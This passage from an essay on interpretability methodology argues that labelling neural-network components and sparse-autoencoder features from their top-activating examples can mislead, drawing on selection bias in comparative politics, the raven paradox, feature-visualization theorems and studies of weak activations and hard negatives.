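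In 1996, Collier and Mahoney held that studying each case in more depth could not solve the problem of selection bias. Tracing how a government came to perform well can reveal a great deal about that government, but doesn't make it typical. Both have since taken a milder view. Collier and colleagues write that selection bias need not arise when researchers trace the causal process within each case, and Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, say the problem lies mainly in generalising beyond the cases studied.

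These positions are compatible. Close study of one case can establish what produced the outcome, but not how often the same combination of causes occurs elsewhere. A historian of three revolutions can limit the conclusions to those three, but someone who labels a component usually can't, because other people will apply the label to inputs the labeller never saw.

### A label that is too narrow

Suppose a component's activation on a passage is 3C + 2S, where C is 1 if the passage is about weapons, S is 1 if it is written in the style of a headline, and each is 0 otherwise. In a corpus of a million passages, each property occurs in 1% of passages, independently of the other. The last column of the table describes a second component, which is active only when both properties are present.

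| Passages | Number | Activation, 3C + 2S | Activation, both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines about weapons | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Other text about weapons | 9,900 | 3 | 0 |
| Headlines about other subjects | 9,900 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 980,100 | 0 | 0 |

The first component's top 100 passages are all headlines about weapons, so a careful reader will label it "headlines about weapons" whether they look at the top 20 or all 100. But of the 10,000 passages with an activation of 3 or more, 9,900 aren't headlines. Someone relying on the label would expect the component to be inactive on a forum post about weapons, but its activation there is 3.

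This mistake is the reverse of the one with "legal documents", where the problem was sensitivity. If we count an activation of 3 or more as active, "headlines about weapons" has a sensitivity of 100% but a predictive value of 1%. This isn't visible in the top 20, where the predictive value is 100%.

Enlarging the corpus can make the label worse. A corpus of 10,000 passages would be expected to contain one headline about weapons and 99 other passages about weapons. The top 20 would then include 19 passages of ordinary text, and the reader would probably write "weapons". At the same rate, a corpus of a million would contain about 100 headlines about weapons, enough to fill the whole top 20.

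Calculating averages is no safer than reading the passages. Suppose the researcher keeps all 19,900 passages with an activation of at least 2. The mean activation is 3.02 for passages about weapons and 2 for the rest, so the apparent effect of weapons is 1.02 instead of 3. The mean is 2.03 for headlines and 3 for other text, so headline style seems to lower the activation by 0.97, when it actually raises it by 2. This happens because a passage that isn't a headline gets into the sample only if it is about weapons.

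Truncation can reverse the apparent effect of a property when the analysis omits another property. Greene cites a result by Chung and Goldberger in which truncation instead shrinks every slope by the same factor, preserving their order of importance. This result requires the average of each explanatory variable to change linearly with the outcome, which is generally not true of rare properties that are either present or absent.

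A regression on both properties together would recover the true effects, 3 and 2, from those 19,900 passages, because ε would then be zero. But the researcher would have to think of both properties. The sample would also need passages that have only one of them, and the top 100 contain none.

Studying a single top passage more closely gives only limited help. A method that divides the activation among its causes would correctly attribute 3 to the subject and 2 to the style, but a reader could easily take that as confirmation that the component detects headlines about weapons. Rewriting the headline as ordinary prose is more informative, since the activation falls only to 3. The rewritten passage is in effect a new case from the range the researcher had cut off, but it doesn't show how many of the corpus's passages about weapons are headlines.

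For the second component, the label "headlines about weapons" is exactly right. Collier and Mahoney leave the corresponding question open for social science, where an unusual combination among extreme cases may result from how they were selected or from causes that really work differently at the extreme. Here, the two components have identical top-100 sets, so reading those examples can't settle the question, but testing a single plain paragraph about weapons can, because it scores 3 on the first component and 0 on the second.

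### What a maximum tells about the rest of a function

The two components are also lowest on the same inputs, so a researcher who knew both extremes still couldn't tell them apart. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove that this problem is very general. They study feature visualization, a technique for image networks that starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to maximize a component's activation. In experiments, they also altered networks so that these images changed completely while the networks behaved practically the same on ordinary photographs.

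The theorem models a component as a function f whose input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and whose activation is also between 0 and 1. It assumes that the technique works perfectly and gives four facts: an input where f is lowest, an input where it is highest, and the activation at each. An observer may use any rule to predict the activation at every other input from these facts. The rule's score is its largest error.

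One rule ignores the two inputs and always guesses that the activation is halfway between its lowest and highest values. Its error never exceeds half the range. The theorem is that, for most kinds of function, no rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule and any function of such a kind, there is another function of the same kind, with the same four facts, on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range.

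The proof needs only two functions of one variable. Both are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1, while the second rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. The four facts fit both functions, but at x = 0.5 the first is at its minimum of 0 and the second is at its maximum of 1. Any single prediction at that point is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, and an observer can't reliably say whether the activation is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

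Geirhos and colleagues then ask how much one would have to know about the function in advance to escape this result.

| What the observer knows about the function | Can the extremes guarantee a good estimate of other activations? | Can they guarantee whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
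| It consists of straight or flat pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic (only rises or only falls) | No | No |
| It is convex (never curves downwards) | No | No |
| It can't be steeper than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is linear in several variables | No | No |
| It is linear in one variable | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A linear function of one variable can be recovered from its minimum and maximum because two points determine a line. Two points don't determine a linear function of two variables. For example, x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both 0 at (0, 1) and both 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. Assuming the function is convex helps slightly, lowering the guaranteed minimum error from half the range to a quarter. Limiting its steepness helps when rising from the minimum to the maximum takes more than half of the permitted steepness,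 which leaves little room for other variation in between.

This also applies to SAE features, even though researchers know the encoder's formula exactly. That formula takes the model's activations as input, but a label describes the feature as a function of text, which includes all the network's layers before the SAE.

A top-k set contains more information than a single maximum, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and differ greatly nearby. The two weapons components agree on the top 100 passages but differ on 19,800 others. Ruling out one of them requires either activations from lower in the range or further knowledge about the function.

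The theorem is about what can be guaranteed, so it doesn't show how often trained networks contain components that mislead in this way. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often this happens. They recommend using feature visualization to explore and suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

Some experimental evidence seems to favour the technique. Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people images that a visualization method had produced for a component's highest and lowest activations, and people did better than chance at picking which of two photographs activated the component strongly. Geirhos and colleagues reply that this is consistent with the theorem, since two components can have the same extremes, and an observer can be right about one and wrong about the other without knowing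 which one they are looking at. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why people succeeded on real networks, where the extremes evidently carry some information. A more practical limitation of the experiment is that one photograph in each pair had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. Someone who believed that the first weapons component detects only headlines about weapons would pass a similar test on text every time, because the test would never include a passage with an activation of 3.

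## What components respond to below their strongest activations

Real components can behave like the invented one, which responded most strongly to headlines about weapons but also to other text about weapons. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained an SAE with 6,144 features on a model that sorts news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. One feature activates most strongly on words like "bombs" and "weapons", almost always in passages about nuclear weapons. At lower activations, between 1.58 and 2.02, it responds to "troops" in a passage about Afghanistan and Iraq, to "threat" in one about Pakistan, and to a passage about a prime minister's political plans. Kerrigan and colleagues think this lower range is about international conflict more broadly.

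Another of their features activates most strongly on the Space Shuttle. At lower activations, it responds to space probes and Star Trek fans, and also to the verb "shuttled" in a passage unrelated to space. Kerrigan and colleagues call this pattern common, but they use the two features as illustrations and don't count how many others show it.

### From Claude 3 Sonnet to tests by decile

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had seen the same tendency in 2024. They took about 1,000 activations of each of four Claude 3 Sonnet features and asked a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well each text fitted the feature's label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Texts with strong activations fitted well, and the ratings fell as the activation weakened. For example, a feature for transit infrastructure responds strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, but its weak activations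 include instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues chose these four features for their straightforward labels, so other features may fit their labels less well.

These ratings show whether weakly activating texts fit a label, but the texts could share something the label leaves out. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoided this problem by testing features without labels. They sorted each feature's activating excerpts into deciles by activation strength. Each question showed four excerpts from one decile and a fifth, the intruder, on which the feature was inactive. The task was to find the intruder, which random guessing would do 20% of the time.

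Paulo and Belrose answered the questions themselves for 56 features from a very small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% in the highest deciles. They also gave the test to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its scores for each feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. Accuracy was lower for weaker activations but stayed well above chance, and for the most interpretable features it was above 75% even in the lower deciles. Many weak activations therefore follow a pattern a reader can recognise.

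However, a feature could pass the test in two deciles while responding to different things in each, such as nuclear weapons in the top decile and troops in a lower one. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran a second version in which all five excerpts activated the feature, but one came from a different decile. Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time when four excerpts came from the highest decile and one from the lowest. If most features represented a single concept that was simply present or absent, excerpts from different deciles would look alike and accuracy would be close to the 20% expected by chance. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features do not represent concepts in this all-or-nothing way.

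The result is also hard to explain if most features measure the degree of a single concept. In that case, spotting one strong excerpt among four weak ones should be about as easy, but Llama's accuracy was about 13%, worse than guessing. This may be because weak excerpts vary more, so one of them often looks odder than the strong one. The 13% is an average over many features, so some of them may still measure degree.

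### A bias that the top images hide

Lower activations can also reveal influences on a component that its top examples don't show. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, showed this with a small classifier for white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. They biased the training images so that squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In the version they examined most closely, this rule held for about 60% of the images. They then ranked images by the classifier's score for "square".

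The six highest-scoring images were all large squares, with no tendency to be on the left. Among six images with scores near zero, three weren't squares but were on the left, where the classifier had learned to expect squares. Someone who looked only at the top six would conclude that the score depends on shape, and perhaps on size. Size probably affects a square's score more than location does, so large squares scored highest wherever they were.

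Measuring the classifier's accuracy wouldn't have exposed the bias either, because at this level of bias it did slightly better on unbiased test images than a classifier trained without any bias. Twelve images are a small sample, and O'Mahony and colleagues knew what to look for because they had created the bias. But they also retrained classifiers using mid-range images from two standard photograph collections with known biases, which made them rely less on misleading cues.

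### Different concepts at different strengths

Some components respond to apparently unrelated things at different activation levels. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, that responds most strongly to snow and skiing but responds to dog-like animals at lower activations. Labelling methods that rely on the images with the highest activations miss the response to dog-like animals. Another neuron responds mostly to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds of bird at different activation levels.

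Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found something similar in language models when they recorded neurons' activations on texts with known topics. For the neurons most closely associated with a topic, each topic's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution with its own centre, and the distributions had limited overlap. The separation was weaker for other neurons and in early layers.

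One neuron in Llama 3.2 3B is mainly associated with science and technology. Texts near the middle of its activation range for that topic are about microprocessors and similar products. Those near the upper end mix technology with business, as in an article about Wi-Fi subscription plans, and those near the lower end include one about long-distance running. The texts that activate a neuron like this most strongly may not be the clearest examples of its main topic.

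### Four explanations for the weak range

Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons why features become less specific as activation weakens. Four explanations matter most for labelling, and each can be tested in a different way.

| Explanation | Why weak examples look different | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Several concepts in one component | The component also responds, less strongly, to a second concept | Making the second concept as clear as possible never brings the activation up to the top range |
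| Interference | Another concept has a direction that overlaps with the component's | Removing the other concept's direction from the model's activations makes the weak activation disappear |
| A dictionary that is too small | The SAE has too few features and uses one for several related concepts | In a larger SAE, the weak examples activate a feature of their own |
| A graded concept | The weak examples show the same concept to a lesser degree | Making the concept more prominent in a weak example raises the activation smoothly to the top range |

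Interference follows from the way an SAE computes its activations. Suppose the model's activations x are a sum of concept directions d_j, each multiplied by a strength s_j. Before the encoder adds its offset and replaces negative values with zero, it computes

w_i · x = s_i (w_i · d_i) + Σ_{j≠i} s_j (w_i · d_j)

The first term is the response to the feature's own concept, and the sum is the interference from all other concepts. If another concept has a strength of 20 and its overlap with the feature, w_i · d_j, is 0.1, it adds 2 to the result even when the feature's own concept is absent. Interference should therefore appear mainly where some other concept is very strong. Looking at what else is active on the weak examples can test this.

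More than one of these explanations could fit the nuclear-weapons feature. A larger SAE might have separate features for nuclear weapons and for troops. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest varying the size and sparsity of their SAEs to reduce the number of unclear features. The feature might also measure the severity of international conflict, with nuclear weapons as the extreme case. Its weaker activations would then fit the same concept as its strongest ones, and "nuclear weapons" would be too narrow a label.

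To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could rewrite the passage about troops to describe a much deadlier war without nuclear weapons. The feature's activation should rise towards the top range if it measures severity, and level off below that range if it combines two concepts. Training a larger SAE would also help, but wouldn't be enough alone, because it might split a graded concept into mild and severe versions.

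The evidence so far doesn't favour one explanation for all components. Haider and colleagues found separate distributions, which suggest that many neurons respond to several concepts. For SAE features, Paulo and Belrose's results are evidence against a simple graded concept in most cases, but they don't show whether the cause is interference, too small a dictionary or something else.

### Why low activations may matter little

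People who rely on top examples can accept all of this and still argue, as Templeton and colleagues do, that weak activations hardly affect what the model does. They expect very weak activations not to be especially meaningful, and point out that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. They also observed that setting activations below some threshold to zero can make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse.

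One reason to expect this is that an activation of 10 contributes ten times as much to the SAE's reconstruction as an activation of 1. But weak activations are usually far more common than strong ones, so their many small contributions can add up to more than the few large ones.

An expected-value plot shows how much of a feature's total activation comes from each range of activation strengths. An ordinary histogram counts the inputs in each range, and an expected-value plot multiplies that count by the activation. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) follows Bricken and colleagues in using such a plot, for a feature that helps a small language model predict "board". The feature is active when, for instance, a text has already mentioned a blackboard and the word "black" appears again.

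Kissane and colleagues wrote a program that finds this pattern in text and used it to colour the bars. Inputs without the pattern were concentrated among the weakest activations, and above that range the feature was highly specific to the pattern. The expected-value plot gives weak activations, and therefore most of these exceptions, less weight than an ordinary histogram does. The method works well here because a program can recognise the pattern. For a concept such as "international conflict", a person or a language model would have to judge the examples in each range.

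Whether the strong range dominates depends on the exact weighting. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 100 inputs and of 1 on 5,000.

| | Strong range | Weak range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 100 | 5,000 |
| Activation on each | 10 | 1 |
| Share of active inputs | 2% | 98% |
| Share of total activation | 17% | 83% |
| Share of total squared activation | 67% | 33% |

Weak activations would dominate an expected-value plot for this feature. They would matter less to the SAE's reconstruction error, which is a sum of squares, so dropping an activation of 1 adds roughly a hundredth as much error as dropping an activation of 10. The observation about rounding is weaker evidence than it seems, because weak activations can add little to the squared error and still make up most of a feature's total activation.

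More generally, if an activation's effect is proportional to its size, the weak range matters more in total when the ratio of weak to strong inputs exceeds the ratio of strong to weak activations. If the effect grows with the square of the activation, the ratio of inputs must exceed the square of the ratio of activations. In the example, weak inputs are 50 times as common and strong activations are 10 times as large, so the weak range matters more in the first case, where the threshold is 10, but not in the second, where it is 100.

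Neither weighting measures the effect on the model's output directly. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives a first approximation. If an intervention changes the model's activations H by Δ(H), its average effect on an output F is about

E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where ∇F(H) measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in H. Setting a feature to zero subtracts its activation times its direction, so the effect depends on both the activation and the output's sensitivity in that direction. An expected-value plot includes only the activation. It could be misleading if the model is already certain of its answer on the strongest examples but undecided on the weaker ones, where a small change could tip the balance. The approximation can also fail for large changes, because the sensitivity may change along the way.

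### Measuring the effect directly

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest inputs. They set one neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, ran the network on a large set of photographs, and recorded the change in its accuracy and its loss (a measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the right answer). The neuron's impact on an image x is

I(x) = (ΔAcc(x) − ΔLoss(x)) / 2

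Here ΔAcc(x) is the neuron's contribution to accuracy on that image, as a share of the network's total accuracy, and ΔLoss(x) is its contribution to the loss, as a share of the total loss. The impact is positive if the neuron helps and negative if it does harm. Top Impact is the share of the total impact, ignoring signs, that comes from a fraction β of images with the highest activations:

TI(β) = Σ_{top β} |I(x)| / Σ_{all} |I(x)|

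If every image mattered equally, Top Impact would equal β. Oikarinen and Weng repeated the measurement for every neuron in the network and averaged the results.

| Highest-activating images included | Top Impact, first layer | Top Impact, last block of layers | Top Impact, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
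| 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Defenders of top examples are right that strong activations matter more individually. MILAN, a well-known labelling method, uses a neuron's top 15 images. On average across layers, each of these has nearly nine times the impact of a typical image, but together they account for only about 0.25% of the neuron's impact. Oikarinen and Weng describe the impact as spread quite evenly across inputs. That description fits the first layer better than the last block, where the top 10% of images account for almost 40% of the impact.

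Oikarinen and Weng also tested whether a label could stand in for the neuron by using it to predict the neuron's activation on each image, inserting the predictions into the network, and checking how closely the network's loss matched the original. A perfect substitute would score 1, and always inserting the neuron's average activation would score 0. Labels from three methods that concentrate on high activations scored between 0.01 and 0.02. Their own descriptions, which combined several weighted concepts and were fitted to the whole range of activations, reached 0.07. Covering the whole range helped, but even these descriptions missed most of what the neurons did.

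No one seems to have published Top Impact figures for language models. The closest evidence comes from Haider and colleagues, who tried to remove a topic from language models by disabling the neurons associated with it. Disabling the neurons completely also harmed performance on other topics. When they intervened only within the activation range typical of the target topic, this harm was smaller by up to 25 percentage points, or up to 14 for Llama. Activations outside that range must therefore have contributed to performance on other topics, although the experiment doesn't separate the effects of strong and weak activations.

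The ResNet-50 results don't carry over directly to SAE features either. Setting an SAE feature to zero changes nothing on tokens where it is already inactive, so if a feature is active on 0.073% of tokens, like the Gemma feature on Neuronpedia, the top 0.073% of tokens necessarily account for all of its impact. For SAE features, it would be more useful to measure what share of the impact comes from, say, the strongest tenth of the tokens on which the feature is active.

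### When frequent weak activations outweigh rare strong ones

The defence is most convincing for a sparse feature whose weak activations are very small and not too numerous. An expected-value plot can show whether a feature meets this condition, and setting the feature to zero separately in each range can show whether its effect on the output follows the same pattern. If the strong range dominates in both tests, a label based on it describes most of what the feature does, even if the weak examples have no clear pattern.

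Many components don't meet these conditions. Most of a ResNet-50 neuron's effect comes from images far below the top 100. According to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), several studies have found SAE features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and some on more than 50%. These include features that track a token's position in the text.

The defence is also about very weak activations, while many of the examples that contradict a label come from the middle of the range. The colour scale for the nuclear-weapons feature suggests that its strongest activations are around 3, and the passages about troops and threats have activations of about 1.8. If passages like these are more than about 1.7 times as common as those about nuclear weapons, they account for more of the feature's total activation. If the feature's effects grow with the square of its activation, they would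 need to be about 2.8 times as common to have a larger total effect. News articles probably mention troops and threats much more often than that, although the feature may be inactive on many of those mentions.

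## Inputs that do not activate the component

SAE features are inactive on nearly the whole corpus. Paulo and colleagues put the activating contexts at less than 0.01% of the relevant total for each feature. There are too many other contexts to read, and most would teach a reader almost nothing. Social scientists have a similar problem with wars and revolutions that never happened, and they took part of their answer from the raven paradox in philosophy.

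### Ravens and recipes

In 1900, the United States had no collapsing state, no peasant revolt and no social revolution. This fits Skocpol's theory that state collapse and peasant revolt bring about social revolutions, but few people would accept it as evidence for the theory.

The philosopher Carl Hempel showed that it is surprisingly hard to explain why. *The Paradox of Confirmation* (Fitelson, 2006) sets out his argument, which starts from two plausible assumptions. The first is that instances support a general claim, so a black raven supports "all ravens are black". The second is that whatever supports a claim also supports any logically equivalent claim. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", and a white cup is an instance of the second version, so it also supports the claim that all ravens are black.

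Suppose someone labels a component as active on every bankruptcy filing. This label is equivalent to the claim that every passage that leaves the component inactive is something other than a bankruptcy filing. A cake recipe that leaves the component inactive is an instance of that claim, so it supports the label.

Hempel accepted the conclusion and tried to explain why it seems wrong. If we already know that an object is a cup, we learn nothing about ravens from its colour. But if we know nothing about an object and then discover that it is neither black nor a raven, we have eliminated one possible counterexample. Fitelson points out that Hempel's formal theory of confirmation cannot accommodate this distinction, and recommends keeping the distinction and replacing the theory with a broadly Bayesian one.

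What we can learn about a label from a passage also depends on what we knew before checking the passage. The table shows which checks could refute each half of the claim that a component is active on all passages with a concept C and on no others.

| What the researcher knows about the passage | What the researcher then checks | Could refute "active on all C"? | Could refute "active only on C"? |
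|---|---|---|---|
| It shows C | Whether the component is active | Yes | No |
| It lacks C | Whether the component is active | No | Yes |
| The component is active | Whether it shows C | No | Yes |
| The component is inactive | Whether it shows C | Yes | No |

Reading top examples is the check in the third row, and running a cake recipe through the model is the check in the second. Only the checks in the first and last rows can reveal a bankruptcy filing that the component misses, and the first is far more efficient.

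Suppose a component is strongly active on 100 passages in a million, all of them bankruptcy filings. Either these are the only filings in the corpus, or there are 200 filings and the component misses half of them. A researcher who starts with even odds and tests filings chosen without regard to activation needs five in a row to activate the component to become more than 95% confident in the first hypothesis, because each one doubles the odds. A researcher who draws inactive passages at random and checks that they aren't filings needs about 29,400 of them. Under the second hypothesis, only about one inactive passage in 10,000 is a filing, so each check changes the odds by about a hundredth of a percent. Hempel was right that the recipe counts as evidence if nobody knew beforehand that it was a recipe, but it is very weak evidence.

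### The Possibility Principle

In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) apply this intuition to comparative research, recommending that researchers choose only negative cases in which the outcome was possible. They count a case as relevant if at least one suspected cause is present, unless something about the case makes the outcome impossible.

Mikkelsen (2017) recounts in *Negative Case Selection* that Skocpol chose non-revolutions of this kind. Japan at the time of the Meiji Restoration faced foreign military pressure and a political crisis much like that of France before its revolution, but had no social revolution. Skocpol attributed this to Japan's bureaucratic state and its lack of a powerful landed upper class to resist reform. The comparison shows that a political crisis alone doesn't produce a revolution. The United States in 1900 could not have shown this, because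 it had no such crisis.

Leaving out irrelevant cases also keeps them from distorting the statistics, although scholars disagree about the direction of the distortion. In *Analytic Induction for Social Research*, Ragin argues that irrelevant cases inflate correlations, because a case with neither the cause nor the outcome counts as support. According to *Appendix F*, a note on case selection in a study of economic nationalism, Mahoney and Goertz worry mainly that irrelevant cases hide real relationships.

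Both effects are possible, and each rule prevents one of them. Suppose 40 countries could have had a revolution, and foreign threat makes no difference. Ten had both a threat and a revolution, ten had only a threat, ten had only a revolution and ten had neither, so the correlation is 0. Adding 360 countries with neither, which the inclusion rule would have kept out, raises it to 0.47 although the original 40 are unchanged. Now suppose threat does matter, with 15 countries having both, 15 having neither and five in each of the other two groups. The correlation is 0.5. If we ignore the exclusion rule and add 20 countries that faced a threat but for some other reason could not have had a revolution, the correlation falls to 0.13.

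For a network component, the 360 extra countries correspond to passages that lack the concept and leave the component inactive. These passages are counted in cell d of the table that defined predictive value and sensitivity. Neither measure uses d, so adding unrelated passages, such as cake recipes, can't improve them. Accuracy, correlation and specificity in the medical sense all use d. For example, if a feature is active on 0.01% of contexts, predicting that it is never active is 99.99% accurate.

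Activation counts as possible here if someone who had seen the top examples could reasonably have expected it. The word needs this slightly different meaning because a component is deterministic, so it could never have been active on a passage that leaves it inactive. For the bankruptcy component, the inclusion rule would admit passages that share at least one suspected trait with the top examples, such as legal vocabulary, a company in debt or a court case number. If the researcher already knew, for instance, that the component is active only on digits, the exclusion rule would make every other token irrelevant, even in a bankruptcy filing.

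### Where to draw the line

The main objection to the principle is that "possible" is usually a matter of degree. *Appendix F* explains that Mahoney and Goertz ask researchers to choose and justify a cutoff for each continuous variable, often a fairly high one. The study tried each variable's median and then its mean as the cutoff, and both excluded a negligible number of cases. According to the appendix, any such cutoff is subjective, and discarding cases may hide interesting observations.

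Ragin uses mass protests against austerity measures that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) imposed on indebted countries to show that a comparison group can be defined in several ways. The countries with protests are easy to list. The relevant countries without protests could be all less developed countries, only those with large debts, only those that had recently negotiated over their debts, only those subject to IMF conditions, or only those subject to severe ones. Each definition is defensible and gives a different comparison group.

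Mikkelsen accepts the principle but thinks some researchers set negative cases aside too quickly. These researchers first use Qualitative Comparative Analysis, a method based on set theory, to find combinations of conditions that are sufficient for an outcome, and then trace the causal process within individual cases. Many of them study a negative case only if it contradicts their explanation or closely matches a positive case. Mikkelsen argues that other negative cases are also useful, because the process that leads to the outcome may begin in them and then break down.

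Ragin also notes that the negative cases may have little in common. People who did not vote Republican include those who voted for Democrats, those who refused to vote and those who forgot. According to Fitelson, the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine gave a related answer to the raven paradox. He thought that instances support a general claim only if it concerns natural kinds, and that non-black things and non-ravens are too miscellaneous to be natural kinds. Passages that do not activate the component are just as miscellaneous, so it helps to ask why the component is inactive on a particular passage. The passage may fall just outside the concept, or it may fall inside the concept and still not activate the component.

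### Hard negatives

A hard negative is an input that closely resembles the activating ones but does not activate the component. Hard negatives show where a concept ends. If a contract dispute does not activate the bankruptcy component, that is evidence against the label "legal documents". A cake recipe that does not activate it is consistent with both "legal documents" and "bankruptcy".

Suppose a test of the label contains equal numbers of activating and inactive passages. Someone who knows only the label guesses which passages activate the component, and always judges correctly whether a passage fits the label. As before, legal documents make up 5% of the corpus, and one in 500 of them activates the component.

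| Share of the inactive passages that are legal documents | Score for "legal documents" | Score for "bankruptcy filings" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (random choice) | 97.5% | almost 100% |
| 25% | 87.5% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 75% | almost 100% |
| 100% | 50% | almost 100% |

With randomly chosen negatives, a label with a sensitivity of 0.2% scores 97.5%, because the guesser accepts every activating passage and is wrong only about the 1 in 20 inactive passages that are legal documents. When all the inactive passages are legal documents, the label scores 50%, which is no better than chance. The right label's score barely drops, so the gap between the two labels grows from under 3 points to 50.

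The table also shows that the objection in *Appendix F* applies to components. The score for "legal documents" can be anything between 50% and 97.5%, depending on how similar the researcher makes the negatives. Such a score means little unless the researcher also reports how they chose the negatives.

People also find random negatives easy to recognize. In a test for human raters, Tian and colleagues included 16 mismatched texts, each written for another, randomly chosen feature. The raters judged all 16 "weakly related" or "unrelated" to the examples beside them. A label could be far too broad and still separate texts like these from the activating ones.

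### Finding near misses

One way to find hard negatives uses the SAE itself. Each feature i has a decoder direction d_i, and the similarity of two features is the cosine of the angle between their directions:

cos(d_i, d_j) = d_i · d_j / (|d_i| |d_j|)

The cosine similarity between two features' directions is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A researcher can pick the features whose directions are most similar to that of the feature under study, then collect passages that activate them but not the studied feature. The neighbours of a bankruptcy feature might be active on contract disputes or on reports of company losses. This method works only if the sparse autoencoder (SAE) has learned a feature for the neighbouring concept. Similar directions show only that two features contribute similarly to the SAE's reconstruction, so the passages that activate them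 may still differ considerably.

Another way is to use sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The researcher finds the inactive passages whose lists are closest to those of the activating passages. This doesn't depend on the SAE and can require little compute. Paulo and colleagues used an embedding model with 400 million parameters to compare labels with contexts, and found that one with 7 billion did not do significantly better. But embeddings mostly reflect what a passage is about, and some components respond to spelling, punctuation or position.

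Suppose a feature is active on every word beginning with "sta", such as "station", "start" and "staff", except "state". In a corpus of a million words, 5,000 begin with "sta", and 1,500 of those are "state". Every top example begins with "sta", so a reader who notices the spelling will label the feature "words beginning with 'sta'". As a detector of those words, the feature has a predictive value of 100%, because it is active on no other words, and a sensitivity of 70%, because it is active on 3,500 of the 5,000.

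A random sample of 50 inactive words would probably miss the exception, since the chance that it includes even one "state" is about 7%. Embeddings wouldn't help much either, because the passages closest in meaning to one about a railway station are about depots and platforms. The feature's inactivity on those is useful to a reader who suspected that it was about transport, but it doesn't test the label on "state". Searching for words that begin with "st" works much better. It finds "still", "street" and "story", on which the feature is inactive as the label predicts, and soon "state", on which the label wrongly predicts that the feature is active.

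Whether "state" is a hard negative depends on the label. It is a near miss that confirms where the concept ends if one has already adopted the label "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'". Under the simpler label "words beginning with 'sta'", it is an exception, which could mean that the label is wrong or that the feature is an imperfect detector of what the label describes.

### Inputs that fit the label but leave the component inactive

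An exception can reveal a condition that the original explanation left out. Mikkelsen uses Avdagic's study of why some European governments in the 1990s made social pacts, which are agreements with unions and employers on economic policy. In Avdagic's account of Italy, economic problems and the government's political weakness led it to bring unions and employers together, which produced agreement and then a pact. Swedish governments also brought unions and employers together, in 1996, 1998 and 2001, but all three attempts failed, so government engagement can't be enough to produce a pact. Mikkelsen suggests adding the condition that the unions must be united enough to accept a deal.

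Labels need the same kind of test. To find inputs for it, researchers can ask a language model to write texts that fit the label, or search an existing corpus for them. Tian and colleagues also mention work by Gao and others, who avoid a written label by fitting short word patterns with wildcards to the activating texts and then searching for other texts that match. All of these methods rely on some description of the feature, so if the matching texts don't activate it, the problem may be in either the description or the feature.

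This ambiguity is less serious for a neuron. The neuron is part of the network, so any mismatch counts against the description, as it did in Huang and colleagues' audit of GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. An SAE feature is an approximation that another network has learned, so it can fail to activate on inputs that a good description covers.

This is why Tian and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini imitate the examples directly, without a description. When they tried adding automated labels to the request, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general or imprecise. They took each feature's examples from 2 million tokens of text and kept ten tokens on either side of the activating one. They used the ten strongest examples and sampled five more, favoring higher activations.

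The examples still come mostly from the top of the range, so the test measures whether a feature is reliably active on texts that resemble its strongest examples. A feature like the one for nuclear weapons, which also responds weakly to troops and threats, might pass even if it was inactive on most texts about troops.

### Did the new texts really fit?

GPT-4.1-mini may have misunderstood the examples and written texts that should not have activated the feature. Tian and colleagues checked this by asking people to compare 102 texts with examples that had activated a feature. They used only features with high interpretability scores and didn't tell the raters where each text came from.

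| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini's imitations that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
| Other texts that did activate the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
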